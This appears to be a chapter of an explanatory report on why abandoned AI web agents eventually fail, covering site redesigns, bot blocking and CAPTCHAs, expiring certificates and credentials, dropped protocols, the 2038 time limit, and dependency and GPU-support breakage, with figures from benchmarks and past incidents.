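The most realistic test of redesigns used GitLab, a website where programmers store and discuss code. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) ran 180 tasks on GitLab 15.7 and on two later versions, 16.11 and 18.9. All the agents used GPT-5.3 Codex. Agents that started without memory of the site did better on the newer versions than on 15.7. El Hattami and colleagues suggest that the newer pages identified their controls more consistently and may have been more like the pages in the model's training data.

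The redesigns did hurt two of the three agents when they relied on memories from the old version:

| Memory system | Success on 18.9, starting fresh | Success on 18.9, with memory from 15.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The first two systems had often saved details that no longer matched the page, such as identifiers for particular buttons. SKILL.nb keeps a plain-language description alongside the code for each step. It checks whether the page is in the expected state. If the code no longer works, the agent follows the description instead.

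Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) also found in *SkillShift-Bench* that saved procedures worked less well after a site changed. They tested agents on 355 tasks on GitLab, the online-shop system Magento and the publishing system WordPress. One method's success rate fell from 53.7% on the version where it had learned its procedures to 41.8% on a changed version or theme. It fell to 15.8% when the changed site also had pop-ups that blocked the page until the agent dealt with them. Pop-ups on the original version cut success to 24.4%, a larger drop than the change of version or theme caused.

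In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) distorted pages more severely than a normal redesign would. They built ten websites with 149 tasks and gave each model both the page's code and screenshots. The table shows the share of checkpoints (intermediate goals) that two of the models reached.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original site | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Elements resized, rotated and moved | 49.1% | 41.6% |
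| Pop-ups | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 23.4% | 28.9% |

People reached every checkpoint in all four conditions. The models had the most trouble when a familiar-looking button worked in an unfamiliar way.

Changing only a site's appearance may make little difference to an agent. Gao (2026), in *Affora*, displayed the same controls in 16 visual themes. Agents that read the page's code completed 99.5% of tasks, the same share as with the browser's standard controls. Agents that worked from an image of the page completed 92%, compared with 94% for the standard controls. Gao also built the same controls in different ways. A mid-range model succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML, the basic language of web pages, but only 68% to 87% of the time with eight popular libraries of ready-made components such as buttons and menus. A council could therefore make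 its site harder for an agent to use by changing the underlying software, even if residents saw no difference.

The effect of a redesign also depends on whether the model receives the page as text or as a screenshot. Many scaffolds send it the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's contents and controls that browsers provide for screen readers. Others send a screenshot, sometimes with numbered marks on everything clickable. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) made six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, in styles from the early web to today's. With marked screenshots, the small open-weight model Qwen-3 VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version. With text, its completion rate varied by only about eight percentage points across versions.

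Further training on one version of a site can make an agent worse at using other versions. Ishmam and Marino trained another small model, Qwen-3 4B, on the oldest version, where it then completed 23.0% of tasks. On the modern-looking fifth version, its completion rate fell from 18.8% before the training to 9.7% after. This could affect a self-hosted agent whose author trained its model on sites as they looked at the time.

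Stronger models depend less on the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini succeeded on 83.1% of tasks with the tree and 48.9% with unmarked screenshots, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on 81.5% with the tree and 83.8% with the screenshots.

Model-driven agents that read each page afresh are much less likely to break when a site is redesigned than older scripts that rely on fixed locators. A broken locator fails on every run until someone fixes it, while a model that struggles with a new layout may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Agents that reuse saved clicks can still break the way those scripts do, and no agent can use a function that the site has removed.

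### Refusing automated visitors

A site can also block a program without changing the page. The simplest way is to return an error code: 401 if the visitor has to log in, 403 if access is forbidden, or 429 if the visitor has sent too many requests. A site may instead show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, or a login challenge, such as a request for a code sent to the account holder's phone. Sites that use behavioural detection look for signs of automation in how a visitor moves the mouse, types and times requests.

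When Zhang requested 7,293 pages with a simple script in October 2026, 21.5% returned one of those three refusal codes. The figure was between 15% and 19% for sites in the three popularity bands he sampled, and 25.7% for pages that AI systems had cited. An automated browser would be refused outright less often, since Zhang's browser received code 200 for 43.5% of the pages that had refused the script.

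However, 20.9% of the pages that returned code 200 to the script lacked their main content. Most often the script received only menus and footers, because the site loads the rest with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. If the council rebuilt its site this way, the planning agent's simple page request would stop returning notices, even if the council didn't intend to block anyone. Among the cited pages that returned code 200, 8.2% were block pages or challenges such as CAPTCHAs, and two thirds of these came from four publishing and document sites.

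A supervised agent can ask its owner for help, but an abandoned agent has nobody to take over when it gets stuck. *AgentBay* (2025) describes a system that lets a person take over the agent's browser. In its tests, the agent failed 36% of CAPTCHAs and could never enter passwords, while a person needed 15 to 20 seconds to complete a CAPTCHA.

Agents react differently when a CAPTCHA stops them. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), the Claude extension for the Chrome browser refused to solve one kind of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts. Some agents using Claude models cited safety guidelines against getting around such checks. Another agent, Skyvern, sometimes reloaded the page in an apparently endless loop or kept posting to the test site. Left unattended, such an agent could run up a bill for model calls without making progress.

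### The dispute over agent access

Site owners object mainly to programs that take their content without sending visitors in return. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) quotes figures from Cloudflare, whose network carries more than 16% of internet traffic. In mid-2025, Google's crawler, which collects pages for its search engine, fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers unless the site owner chose to admit them. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers.

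A crawler that collects millions of pages for a company is very different from an agent that reads one page a day for its owner. Agent developers argue that a program acting on a person's instructions should have the same access as that person. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon argued that Comet was entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and hiding that it was an agent. Perplexity replied that the customers had authorised the access.

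One possible compromise is signed identification, in which the agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request and the site checks it against a public key from the agent's developer. The site can then admit agents it recognises and refuse others. This wouldn't help an agent abandoned before its developer had heard of such signatures. If more sites began to require them, the agent would lose access to those sites even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

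A council has little reason to keep people from reading its public notices, and the planning agent isn't an AI company's crawler. But the council may use a security service whose default settings nobody at the council has checked. If that service started blocking all unidentified programs, it could stop the planning agent and thousands of other agents on the same day.

### Which obstacle matters more

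For an agent with fixed locators, redesigns are probably a greater danger than blocking. Nearly half of Mind2Web's recorded tasks had become invalid or outdated in two years, and blocking would have to shut the agent out of about half its sites in the same time to do as much damage. Zhang's figures don't show whether that happens, because they give the number of pages that blocked a script in one month but not how many of those had previously allowed it. The difference matters because an agent's author would have noticed any site that blocked the agent from the start.

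For a model-driven agent that reads each page afresh, being blocked is probably a greater danger than a new layout. The GitLab upgrades didn't measurably harm such agents, but even a very capable model can't read a page that the site won't send. A site can also change so much that a task no longer exists, as happened to 12% of the tasks that Pan and colleagues checked after about a year.

The agent's log can help to show which of these has happened:

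| Cause | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| A locator finds nothing | "Element not found" or a timeout at the same step every day |
| A locator finds the wrong element | No error, but empty or strange results |
| A model struggles with a new layout or pop-ups | More steps and higher model costs, with failures on some days |
| The site now loads its content with JavaScript | Code 200 and a short text made up of menus and footers |
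| The site refuses the program | Code 401, 403 or 429 |
| The site shows a CAPTCHA or block page | Code 200 and a short text about access or security, or repeated reloading |
| The site asks for a new login | A redirect to the login page |

Many scaffolds record only the status code and the model's final answer. If the council's site began sending the planning agent a block page with code 200, the log would look the same as on a morning without relevant notices, unless the model mentioned the block in its answer.

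## Expiring certificates and credentials, dropped protocols and date limits

A council can redesign its website at any time, but the site's certificate contains an expiry date, as do many of the tokens and keys in an agent's settings file. These dates would make it easy to predict when an abandoned agent would stop working, except that other programs automatically renew many of these certificates and credentials.

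### How a program checks a certificate

When the planning agent's scaffold connects to the council's site, the server sends its certificate before it sends any page. The certificate contains the site's name, a public key, a start date, an end date and the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates. The scaffold then goes through these steps:

1. It compares the name in the certificate with the address it asked for.
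2. It checks that the current date, according to the office computer's own clock, falls between the start and end dates.
3. It checks the signature. The authority usually signs with an intermediate certificate, which the server sends along with its own.
4. It follows the signatures upwards until it reaches a root certificate in its trust list, the stored list of authorities it accepts.
5. It has the server sign some fresh data, which proves that the server holds the private key belonging to the certificate.

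If any step fails, the scaffold closes the connection before requesting the page, so the log shows a message such as "certificate verify failed" instead of a status code. A wrong clock has the same effect. If the clock resets to 2015, every current certificate appears not yet valid.

Some programmers turn off the certificate check to get rid of an error. An expired certificate can't stop an agent that skips this check, but the agent will also send its secret keys to any impostor who intercepts the connection.

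### Whose certificate has expired

If the council forgets to renew the site's certificate, the planning agent fails the next morning. But every resident's browser also shows a warning, so the council will probably fix the problem within a day or two. The agent tries again each morning, so it recovers without help.

An expired certificate causes more trouble if it belongs to the agent. An agent needs a certificate if other programs connect to it over the public internet, for example because it offers an MCP server or receives messages from a chat service. Those programs stop connecting once the certificate expires. The agent can still send its own requests, so it may keep working almost as before if it runs on a schedule. An agent that acts only on incoming messages stops working.

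The agent's trust list can also become outdated. Certificate authorities occasionally introduce new roots, and a program using a list saved before a root existed can't verify certificates that depend on it, even if the council has renewed its certificate on time. Windows updates its own list, but many programs don't use it. Python programs that fetch pages with the popular Requests library normally read a list from a separate package, certifi, which stays the same until someone installs a newer version. The planning agent's list could therefore date from the day its author wrote the agent, even on a computer that installs updates every month.

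A frozen list should still last for years. The main root of Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, expires in June 2035. Mozilla, whose list certifi copies, stops trusting a root for websites 15 years after its key was created, which for this root is 2030. Let's Encrypt will need newer roots by then, but an authority can sign a new root with an old one to keep older programs working for a while. An agent with a list from 2026 can probably check Let's Encrypt's certificates into the early 2030s.

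### Shorter certificates and automatic renewal

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for public certificates through the CA/Browser Forum. In April 2025 its members voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records votes in favour from 25 authorities and from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, with five abstentions and no votes against.

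The dates and limits in this table come from Helme's *shorter certificates are coming*. The last column assumes that a program renews each certificate after two thirds of its life, which is fairly common.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Time left if the renewal program breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 133 to 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 67 to 200 days |
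| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 33 to 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 16 to 47 days |

A renewal program that breaks just after a renewal leaves a certificate with its full life ahead of it. One that breaks just before the next renewal leaves a third. If the breakdown is equally likely at any moment in between, then for a certificate with lifetime L,

average time left = 2L / 3

which is about 265 days under the old limit and 31 under the final one. The odd figure of 47 has a similar origin. Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, explained that he had raised the limit from 45 so that authorities could comfortably issue 45-day certificates, which their customers would renew on day 30.

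Short certificate lifetimes make no difference to an abandoned agent as long as its renewal program works. The program contacts the certificate authority, proves that it controls the domain and installs the new certificate, and it can do this twelve times a year as easily as once. But someone still has to pay for the domain, and the authority has to accept the program's requests. In June 2021 Let's Encrypt shut down the first version of its renewal protocol, and programs that supported only that version could no longer get certificates.

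The new limits can also break a renewal program that has worked for years. For example, a script that runs every 90 days and requests the longest certificate available will work until March 2029. After that, it will leave the server without a valid certificate for 43 of every 90 days.

The forum's main argument for the change is that a certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue but may since have changed. For instance, the previous owner of a domain may still hold a valid certificate for it after it changes hands. Authorities may also reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain. The limit on reuse is now 200 days and will fall to 10 by March 2029 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). A certificate can therefore remain valid for up to 400 days after the last check under today's rules, and up to 57 days under the final ones.

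Authorities can revoke a certificate before it expires, but the ballot describes revocation as slow and inconsistent, and the enforcement of expiry dates as "incredibly reliable". Stopping renewals is therefore a more dependable way to cut off an abandoned agent's server than revoking its certificate.

These rules cover only certificates for servers on the public internet. A company that issues certificates for its own devices can choose any lifetime, and a long one makes the expiry date easy to forget.

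### Failures in 2021 and 2025

Let's Encrypt was too new in 2015 to appear in most trust lists, so an older certificate authority, IdenTrust, vouched for it with a root called DST Root CA X3. That root expired on 30 September 2021. Most devices had Let's Encrypt's own root by then, but many that had not been updated for about five years did not. Programs using version 1.0.2 of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, could fail even with the new root in their list, because they followed the server's signatures up to the expired root and stopped there. Shopify and the accounting service Xero were among the businesses that had trouble that day.

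Deleting the root from the list fixed the problem. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, did this in an update shortly before the root expired, so computers that installed the update were not affected. Old Android phones kept working because Android ignores the end dates of the roots in its list and IdenTrust had signed a certificate for Let's Encrypt that lasted three years longer than the root.

Google's second-generation Chromecast, a device for playing video on a television, failed on 9 March 2025 because a private ten-year intermediate certificate expired. Phones could no longer verify the device, although its hardware was fine and its software hadn't changed. Google began sending out a fix within days, but people who had reset their Chromecasts in the meantime had to wait longer.

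Five days later, a root certificate inside the Firefox browser expired. Mozilla had put a replacement in version 128, released in July 2024, so anyone who had let Firefox update itself noticed nothing. In older versions, add-ons and copy-protected video could stop working, but the browser still opened ordinary pages. An agent pinned to an old Firefox would have had a problem only if it needed one of the features that failed.

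### Secure Boot and the DNS root key

Two much larger groups of computers faced fixed dates in 2026, and very few of them stopped working.

In Secure Boot, a PC's firmware (the software built into the motherboard) uses stored certificates to verify the program that starts Windows. Microsoft issued the three original certificates in 2011. One expired on 24 June 2026, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*. Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026) confirms that all three had expired by 11 November.

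Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that PCs without the replacement certificates still start, run normally and install ordinary Windows updates, but can't receive new protections for the startup process. The Secure Boot expiry dates limit what Microsoft can sign with the old certificates from then on, whereas an expired website certificate stops a connection because the visitor's program checks the end date against the clock every time.

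Some older PCs may never get the new certificates. In July 2026 Microsoft blocked the update on some machines where it was failing, and Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reported that devices without support from their manufacturer might be unable to install it. These PCs become less secure but keep running. However, Windows Report's *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update Risks* warns that some PCs may fail to start after a firmware reset, which could end an agent running on them.

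The next deadline for Windows machines is the expiry of the certificates they use to confirm that they are connecting to Microsoft's genuine update servers. TechSpot's *Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates* (2026) gives the expiry dates as 17 May 2027 for some long-term editions and 19 June 2027 for most others. Most supported versions need the July 2026 update or a later one to stay connected. An office computer that updates itself already has it. One that doesn't will keep running the agent but will get no further updates from that service.

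The other date of 2026 concerned DNS, the system that turns web addresses into server locations. Agents usually use a resolver, a program that looks up names for other programs, often on a router or at an internet provider. Many resolvers check signatures on the answers, starting from a single root key. On 11 October ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, replaced that key for only the second time. A resolver with only the old key could then fail to look up names.

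ICANN had published the new key 21 months earlier. Resolvers that update automatically accept a new key after seeing it for 30 days, and ICANN reported in July that more than 95% of the resolvers sending it data had done so. Other resolvers get the key through software updates. The change went ahead on time, and *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, adds that ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems.

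Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* includes two such reports. An administrator found that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so emails piled up. The owner of an Asus router said that its firmware knew only the old key and that lookups failed when checking was switched on. An abandoned agent behind that router could lose access to the web even if nothing was wrong with its own code. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, warned that trouble was most likely where AI-written code set up its own DNS configuration. An agent that wrote its own network settings could face this risk.

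The first two root keys each lasted about eight years. The present one may last only three, because ICANN plans to generate a successor in 2027 and phase out the current key in 2029. The successor will use a different signature algorithm, so a resolver will have to support that algorithm as well as obtain the new key.

### Protocols that servers stop accepting

An agent and a server must both support the encryption protocol TLS. Version 1.0 dates from 1999, 1.1 from 2006, 1.2 from 2008 and 1.3 from 2018.

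TLS 1.0 and 1.1, the two oldest versions, disappeared slowly. In October 2018 the main browser makers announced that they would drop both in 2020. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standard, withdrew them in March 2021, but this didn't disconnect anyone, because each server's operator decides which versions to accept. Amazon's cloud began to require version 1.2 in 2023, and Microsoft set 3 February 2026 as the date for its Azure storage service to do the same. A program that could use only TLS 1.0 when version 1.2 came out in 2008 would have been able to connect to Amazon's cloud for about 15 more years and to Azure storage for more than 17.

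Most agents use recent libraries that support TLS 1.3, so they are not at risk yet. If servers take as long to drop TLS 1.2 as they took to drop earlier versions, counting from the release of 1.3 in 2018, agents limited to 1.2 will lose access between about 2033 and 2036. That estimate is based on only one precedent, and a serious weakness in TLS 1.2 could bring the date forward.

New signature methods are a nearer problem for programs that check signatures themselves. In 2027 Microsoft will start signing Windows software by default with algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, according to its *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing*. Microsoft advises customers to ask whether their software pins Microsoft's certificates or keeps a private trust list, since these programs may reject the new signatures. Few agents verify Windows files, but a security program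 that does could block an agent's software by mistake.

Services also drop ways of logging in. In October 2022 Microsoft began switching off password-only access to most mail functions in Exchange Online, its email service for companies. An agent that read a mailbox with a stored username and password lost access, even if the password was still correct.

### Tokens, keys and logins

The usual replacement for a stored password is a pair of tokens. The agent's owner logs in once through a browser, and the service gives the agent an access token and a refresh token. The access token typically works for about an hour, and the agent uses the refresh token to get new ones. An agent that does this every day may keep working for years without another login.

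How long this can last depends on the service's rules. Google cancels a refresh token that nobody has used for six months, which would stop an agent that runs once a year but not one that runs every morning. For most projects that the developer has left in "testing" mode, refresh tokens expire after seven days, so an agent whose owner had been logging in every week would lose access within a week of the last login.

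Other credentials need a person to renew them, whatever the agent does. A client secret, which is a password for a program, lasts at most two years if an administrator creates it in Microsoft's Entra portal. European Union rules require banks to make customers log in again at least every 180 days to let a budgeting program keep reading their accounts. The rule is meant to check that the customer still wants the program to have access, so automating the login would defeat its purpose.

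Keys for hosted models often have no end date and work until someone deletes them or the money runs out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold prepaid credit that expires a year after purchase. An agent that spends a few cents a day could therefore lose most of a $50 balance when the credit expires, unless its owner had turned on automatic top-ups. Payment cards also expire, but card networks send the new details to many merchants, so payments may continue without the owner noticing.

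Leaving a job can cancel several credentials at once. If the planning agent's author scheduled it under her own work account, it would have stopped when the company disabled that account, because Windows could no longer log in to run the task. If she used the computer's built-in system account, her departure would not have stopped it. The token for the neighbours' chat group belongs to her private account, which her former employer can't close.

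### The limit in January 2038

Many computer systems store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1 January 1970 in Universal Time. Older ones keep this number in 32 bits, one of which records whether it is negative. The largest number that fits is

2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647 seconds

A signed 32-bit counter can hold at most 2,147,483,647 seconds, which is 24,855 days and 11,647 seconds. Counting from the start of 1970, it reaches that limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later it typically wraps round to −2³¹, which the computer reads as 20:45:52 on 13 December 1901.

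An agent on such a computer would probably fail at the second step of the certificate check, because the clock would read 1901, before any certificate becomes valid. Its scheduler might also wait 136 years for the next run.

Modern 64-bit systems can count for another 292 billion years or so. The systems that remain exposed include:

- 32-bit Linux programs built with the old time format, even on an updated system, because someone has to rebuild them
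- embedded devices such as older routers and controllers
- some older disk formats, which can't record later file dates
- databases with MySQL's TIMESTAMP columns, which end at that same second

Debian, another version of Linux, moved most of its 32-bit editions to the longer format in August 2025 but left the one for old PCs unchanged. The planning agent should be safe because it runs on an ordinary office computer and keeps its records in a text file. If an agent on an early Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, is still running in eleven years, it may not be safe.

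Programs that calculate future dates will reach the limit earlier. If an agent gives each record a ten-year expiry date and stores it in 32 bits, the dates will start to go wrong in January 2028. Dates written in other formats can exceed the same maximum, 2,147,483,647, at other times. On 1 January 2022, Microsoft's Exchange mail servers stopped delivering messages because their malware scanner wrote the date as 2201010001, which is above that maximum, and administrators had to install a fix.

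### The dates side by side

An abandoned agent can keep working past most of the dates in this table if something renews or updates the affected part in time, but it can't get past the ones that require a person, such as a bank login.

| Clock | Date | Agents it stops | Does automation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public server certificate | Up to 200 days after issue, 47 from March 2029 | Those that other programs connect to | Yes, while the renewal program works |
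| Private certificate | Set by the issuer, sometimes after ten years | Those that depend on the device or service it identifies | Only if the issuer planned for it |
| Stored trust list | Probably the early 2030s for a list from 2026 | Those with a frozen list | Yes, if the list updates itself |
| Secure Boot certificates | June to October 2026 | Almost none | Not needed to keep running |
| Windows Update certificates | 17 May or 19 June 2027 | None directly, but outdated PCs lose updates | Yes, on supported PCs that install updates |
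| DNS root key | 11 October 2026, with another change due by 2029 | Those whose resolver knows only the old key | Usually |
| TLS 1.2 | None set, perhaps 2033 to 2036 | Those without TLS 1.3 | Yes, if the libraries update |
| Google refresh token | After six months without use | Those that run very rarely | Yes, through regular use |
| Google token in testing mode | Seven days after login | Hobby projects that use Google accounts | No |
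| Microsoft client secret | At most two years after creation in the portal | Those that log in to Microsoft services with one | Only if someone has set up replacement |
| EU bank access | Every 180 days | Those that read bank accounts | No |
| Prepaid model credit | Often a year after purchase | Those using a hosted model | Yes, with automatic top-ups |
| 32-bit time | 19 January 2038 | Those on old 32-bit software | Only if updates replace that software |

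## Dependency breakage and format changes in self-hosted agents

Automatic updates keep a self-hosted agent's trust list and encryption current, but they can also break its software. An incompatible new version of a library doesn't affect an agent that never installs it. The agent can break when something reinstalls its software, updates part of it or moves it to different hardware.

*RepoRescue* (2026) is a set of tasks for testing coding agents on projects with this problem. A project qualifies only if its own tests pass in the old software environment and the same code fails them in a modern one.

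How quickly an agent's software fails therefore depends on how often something changes it. As a rough rule,

r ≈ u × p

where u is the number of updates or reinstallations per year and p is the chance that one of them breaks the agent. With monthly updates and a hypothetical 1% risk each time, r is 0.12 per year and the half-life is about 5.8 years. If nothing ever updates the agent, u is zero, and the agent lasts until its hardware fails, it reaches a date limit or an outside service changes.

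### The layers under a local model

To answer a prompt, an inference program loads the model file and does the calculations, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). It uses the GPU through a driver and a set of libraries, which for NVIDIA's GPUs are part of a system called CUDA.

| Layer | What it needs | Change that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | An inference program that reads its format | Updating the program |
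| Inference program | Compiled code that suits the GPU | Replacing the GPU |
| GPU libraries | A recent enough driver | Updating the libraries but not the driver |
| Driver | A GPU and an operating system that it supports | Updating the driver or the operating system |
| Operating system | A compatible computer | Moving to a different kind of computer |

Compatibility between these layers often works in only one direction. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026), a program built with an old version of CUDA continues to work on later drivers, but a new version of CUDA needs a recent enough driver, at least 525 for CUDA 12 and 580 for CUDA 13. Suppose an agent has driver 550 and runs its model with PyTorch, a common AI library. If an update installs a version of PyTorch built for CUDA 13 without also updating the driver, the agent normally loses the use of its GPU.

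### File formats in llama.cpp

llama.cpp is a free inference program that many people use to run open-weight models on ordinary computers. In 2023 its developers made three changes in 101 days that stopped it from reading existing model files. The first two concerned quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that they take up less memory.

- **12 May.** The developers changed the quantisation method. *LLAMA-GGML-v2*, a collection of converted models, warned users that its files required that day's version of the program.
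- **19 May.** They changed it again. The next day TheBloke (2023), who published converted models online, reissued files in the new format.
- **21 August.** They replaced the file format with a new one, GGUF. The program's lead developer, ggerganov (2023), in *GGUF*, warned that all existing models in the old format would become incompatible.

In the forum thread *invalid magic number*, a user reported that the new version of llama.cpp rejected a Llama 2 file. The file's magic number, a short code at the start that identifies its format, was for the old format. The same file worked when the user went back to an earlier version of llama.cpp. An agent that had kept its old copy of the program could have continued to use the file, while an agent that updated itself would have needed someone to convert or replace the file.

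GGUF removed one of the main causes of these breaks. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, explains that older formats stored a model's settings as an unlabelled list, so adding a setting made existing files unreadable. GGUF labels each setting, so developers can add more without breaking old files. The format has lasted more than three years, but the specification marks a few types of quantisation as removed, and a GGUF file that uses one of them may not load in a newer program.

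### GPUs that lose support

CUDA 13 can't build programs for NVIDIA's older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that programs built with earlier versions of CUDA will still run on these GPUs wherever the driver supports them. Driver 580 is the last to support them, and NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives its end of life as June 2028. After that the driver will get no more fixes, but a computer that already has it can keep using it.

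PyTorch dropped the same GPUs in stages:

1. In version 2.11, it removed Volta from one of its builds. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that cuDNN, an NVIDIA library that PyTorch uses, had already dropped Volta, so keeping support would have prevented PyTorch from updating cuDNN.
2. By version 2.12, the standard download came with CUDA 13. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* directed owners of older GPUs to a separate legacy build.
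3. Version 2.14 is the last with a ready-made build for them, according to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026). Existing builds stay available, but anyone who wants a later version on an old GPU has to compile it.

Other developers made similar changes. Modular says in *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX* that its AI software has moved to CUDA 13, and that owners of older GPUs can keep using it if they install a separate compiler and change a setting. Nobody would take those steps for an abandoned agent.

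A routine system update can have the same effect. In December 2025, Arch Linux, a version of Linux that delivers new software continuously instead of in yearly releases, moved to NVIDIA driver 590. Its notice *NVIDIA 590 driver drops Pascal and lower support* warned that the driver would fail to load on computers with Pascal or older GPUs. Their owners had to replace it by hand with a legacy version. Computers still on driver 580 were unaffected.

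An agent can keep working after it loses its GPU. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes a self-hosted program that recognises animals in wildlife camera photographs. If the GPU is unavailable, the program uses the computer's main processor, where it handled 19 images a minute in tests. A language model also runs much more slowly without a GPU, but the planning agent has a whole day to answer each morning's question. It could carry on if its inference program switched to the main processor automatically and the computer had enough memory.

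### Moving to a newer GPU

A program can include its GPU code as machine code, PTX, or both. Machine code is built for one generation of GPU and won't run on the next. PTX is an intermediate form that the driver translates for newer GPUs. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026) says programs built with CUDA versions as old as 2.1 can run on Blackwell, a recent generation, if they include PTX. A program without PTX or Blackwell machine code fails when it tries to use the GPU.

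AI programs differ in which form of code they include. NVIDIA's migration guide lists llama.cpp as compatible with Blackwell GPUs, though some builds have to translate their code first. ONNX Runtime, another inference program, doesn't include PTX in its CUDA component, so NVIDIA recommends rebuilding it. TensorRT prepares models in a format that normally works only with the same version of TensorRT and the same generation of GPU.

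PyTorch builds of versions 2.1 to 2.5 were too old for the RTX 5090, a Blackwell GPU, according to a reply in the forum thread *Support for NVIDIA RTX 5090 (CUDA SM_120)*. A user in another thread, *Is there a PyTorch build that supports NVIDIA RTX 5090*, got the error "no kernel image is available for execution on the device", which means the program contained no code for that GPU.

A program packed into a container can still fail on newer hardware. In *Docker image `vllm/vllm-openai:v0.9.0` doesn't work on 5090*, a user reported that a container with the inference program vLLM worked on an RTX 4090 but not on the newer RTX 5090.

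### Packages that change or disappear

Most scaffolds come with a file that lists the libraries they need. If the file lists `numpy` without a version number, the installer fetches the newest compatible version of NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. Many packages compiled for the previous version didn't work with NumPy 2.0, released in June 2024. Pinning the listed libraries to specific versions helps only partly, because they depend on other libraries that may not be pinned.

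Some agents fetch new versions of their tools every time they start. For example, the usual settings for Playwright's MCP server, which lets an agent control a browser, request `@playwright/mcp@latest`. The agent's author may not think of this as an update, but the agent is exposed to each new release on the day it comes out, including any change like the Anthropic library's switch to a new API version.

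A package can also disappear. In March 2016 a programmer removed left-pad, an 11-line package that adds spaces to text, from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Installations of thousands of other projects failed until npm restored it a few hours later. Programs already running had their own copies and weren't affected. npm has since restricted removals, but Python's registry, PyPI, still lets developers delete their releases.

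Containers have a similar weakness. A container image is a saved copy of a program and its libraries, and publishers usually move the label "latest" to each new image. On a single computer, Docker normally reuses the image it has already downloaded when a container restarts. Kubernetes, which runs containers on many computers, by default checks for a newer image whenever it starts a container labelled "latest". The same agent could stay unchanged for years under Docker but change at its next restart under Kubernetes.

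Operating system updates can break a scaffold too. If an upgrade replaces the version of Python, libraries installed for the old version may no longer load.

### Attempts to run old software again

The worst results come from notebooks, documents in which scientists combine code, text and results. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) tested about 15,800 of them. Only 1,203 (7.6%) ran without errors, and 879 (5.6%) gave the original results.

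Most failures to reproduce computational notebooks probably come from problems present at publication rather than later decay. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), only 2 of 19 notebooks were fully reproducible, but 11 of the 15 clear failures were due to missing data files. A notebook whose data was never published wouldn't have run on anyone else's computer even when it was new. One notebook failed because of mismatched library versions, and another because a pinned version was no longer available to download.

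In *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026), Solarin tried to build container images from 2,000 GitHub repositories that had a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building one. Only 56% produced an image. Some of the others may never have worked, or may have needed settings that Solarin didn't have, so their failures may not be due to software rot. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), researchers could evaluate 13 of 39 saved versions of machine-learning projects at first, and 24 after limited repairs.

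A better test starts with software known to have worked. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) tried to build 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been rebuilt with identical results, and succeeded with 15,831 (83.7%). The versions differ in age, so this doesn't give a yearly failure rate, but it suggests that roughly one in six build recipes that once worked no longer did.

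Nix, a system for installing software, does much better because it records the exact version of everything a program needs, including the compiler. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024), in *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, rebuilt 99.94% of about 14,000 packages from a six-year-old Nix collection. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) extended the test to 709,816 packages from 2017 to 2023 and found a success rate of about 99.8% throughout. Old software can therefore still be rebuilt if someone recorded its dependencies exactly and the source files are still available.

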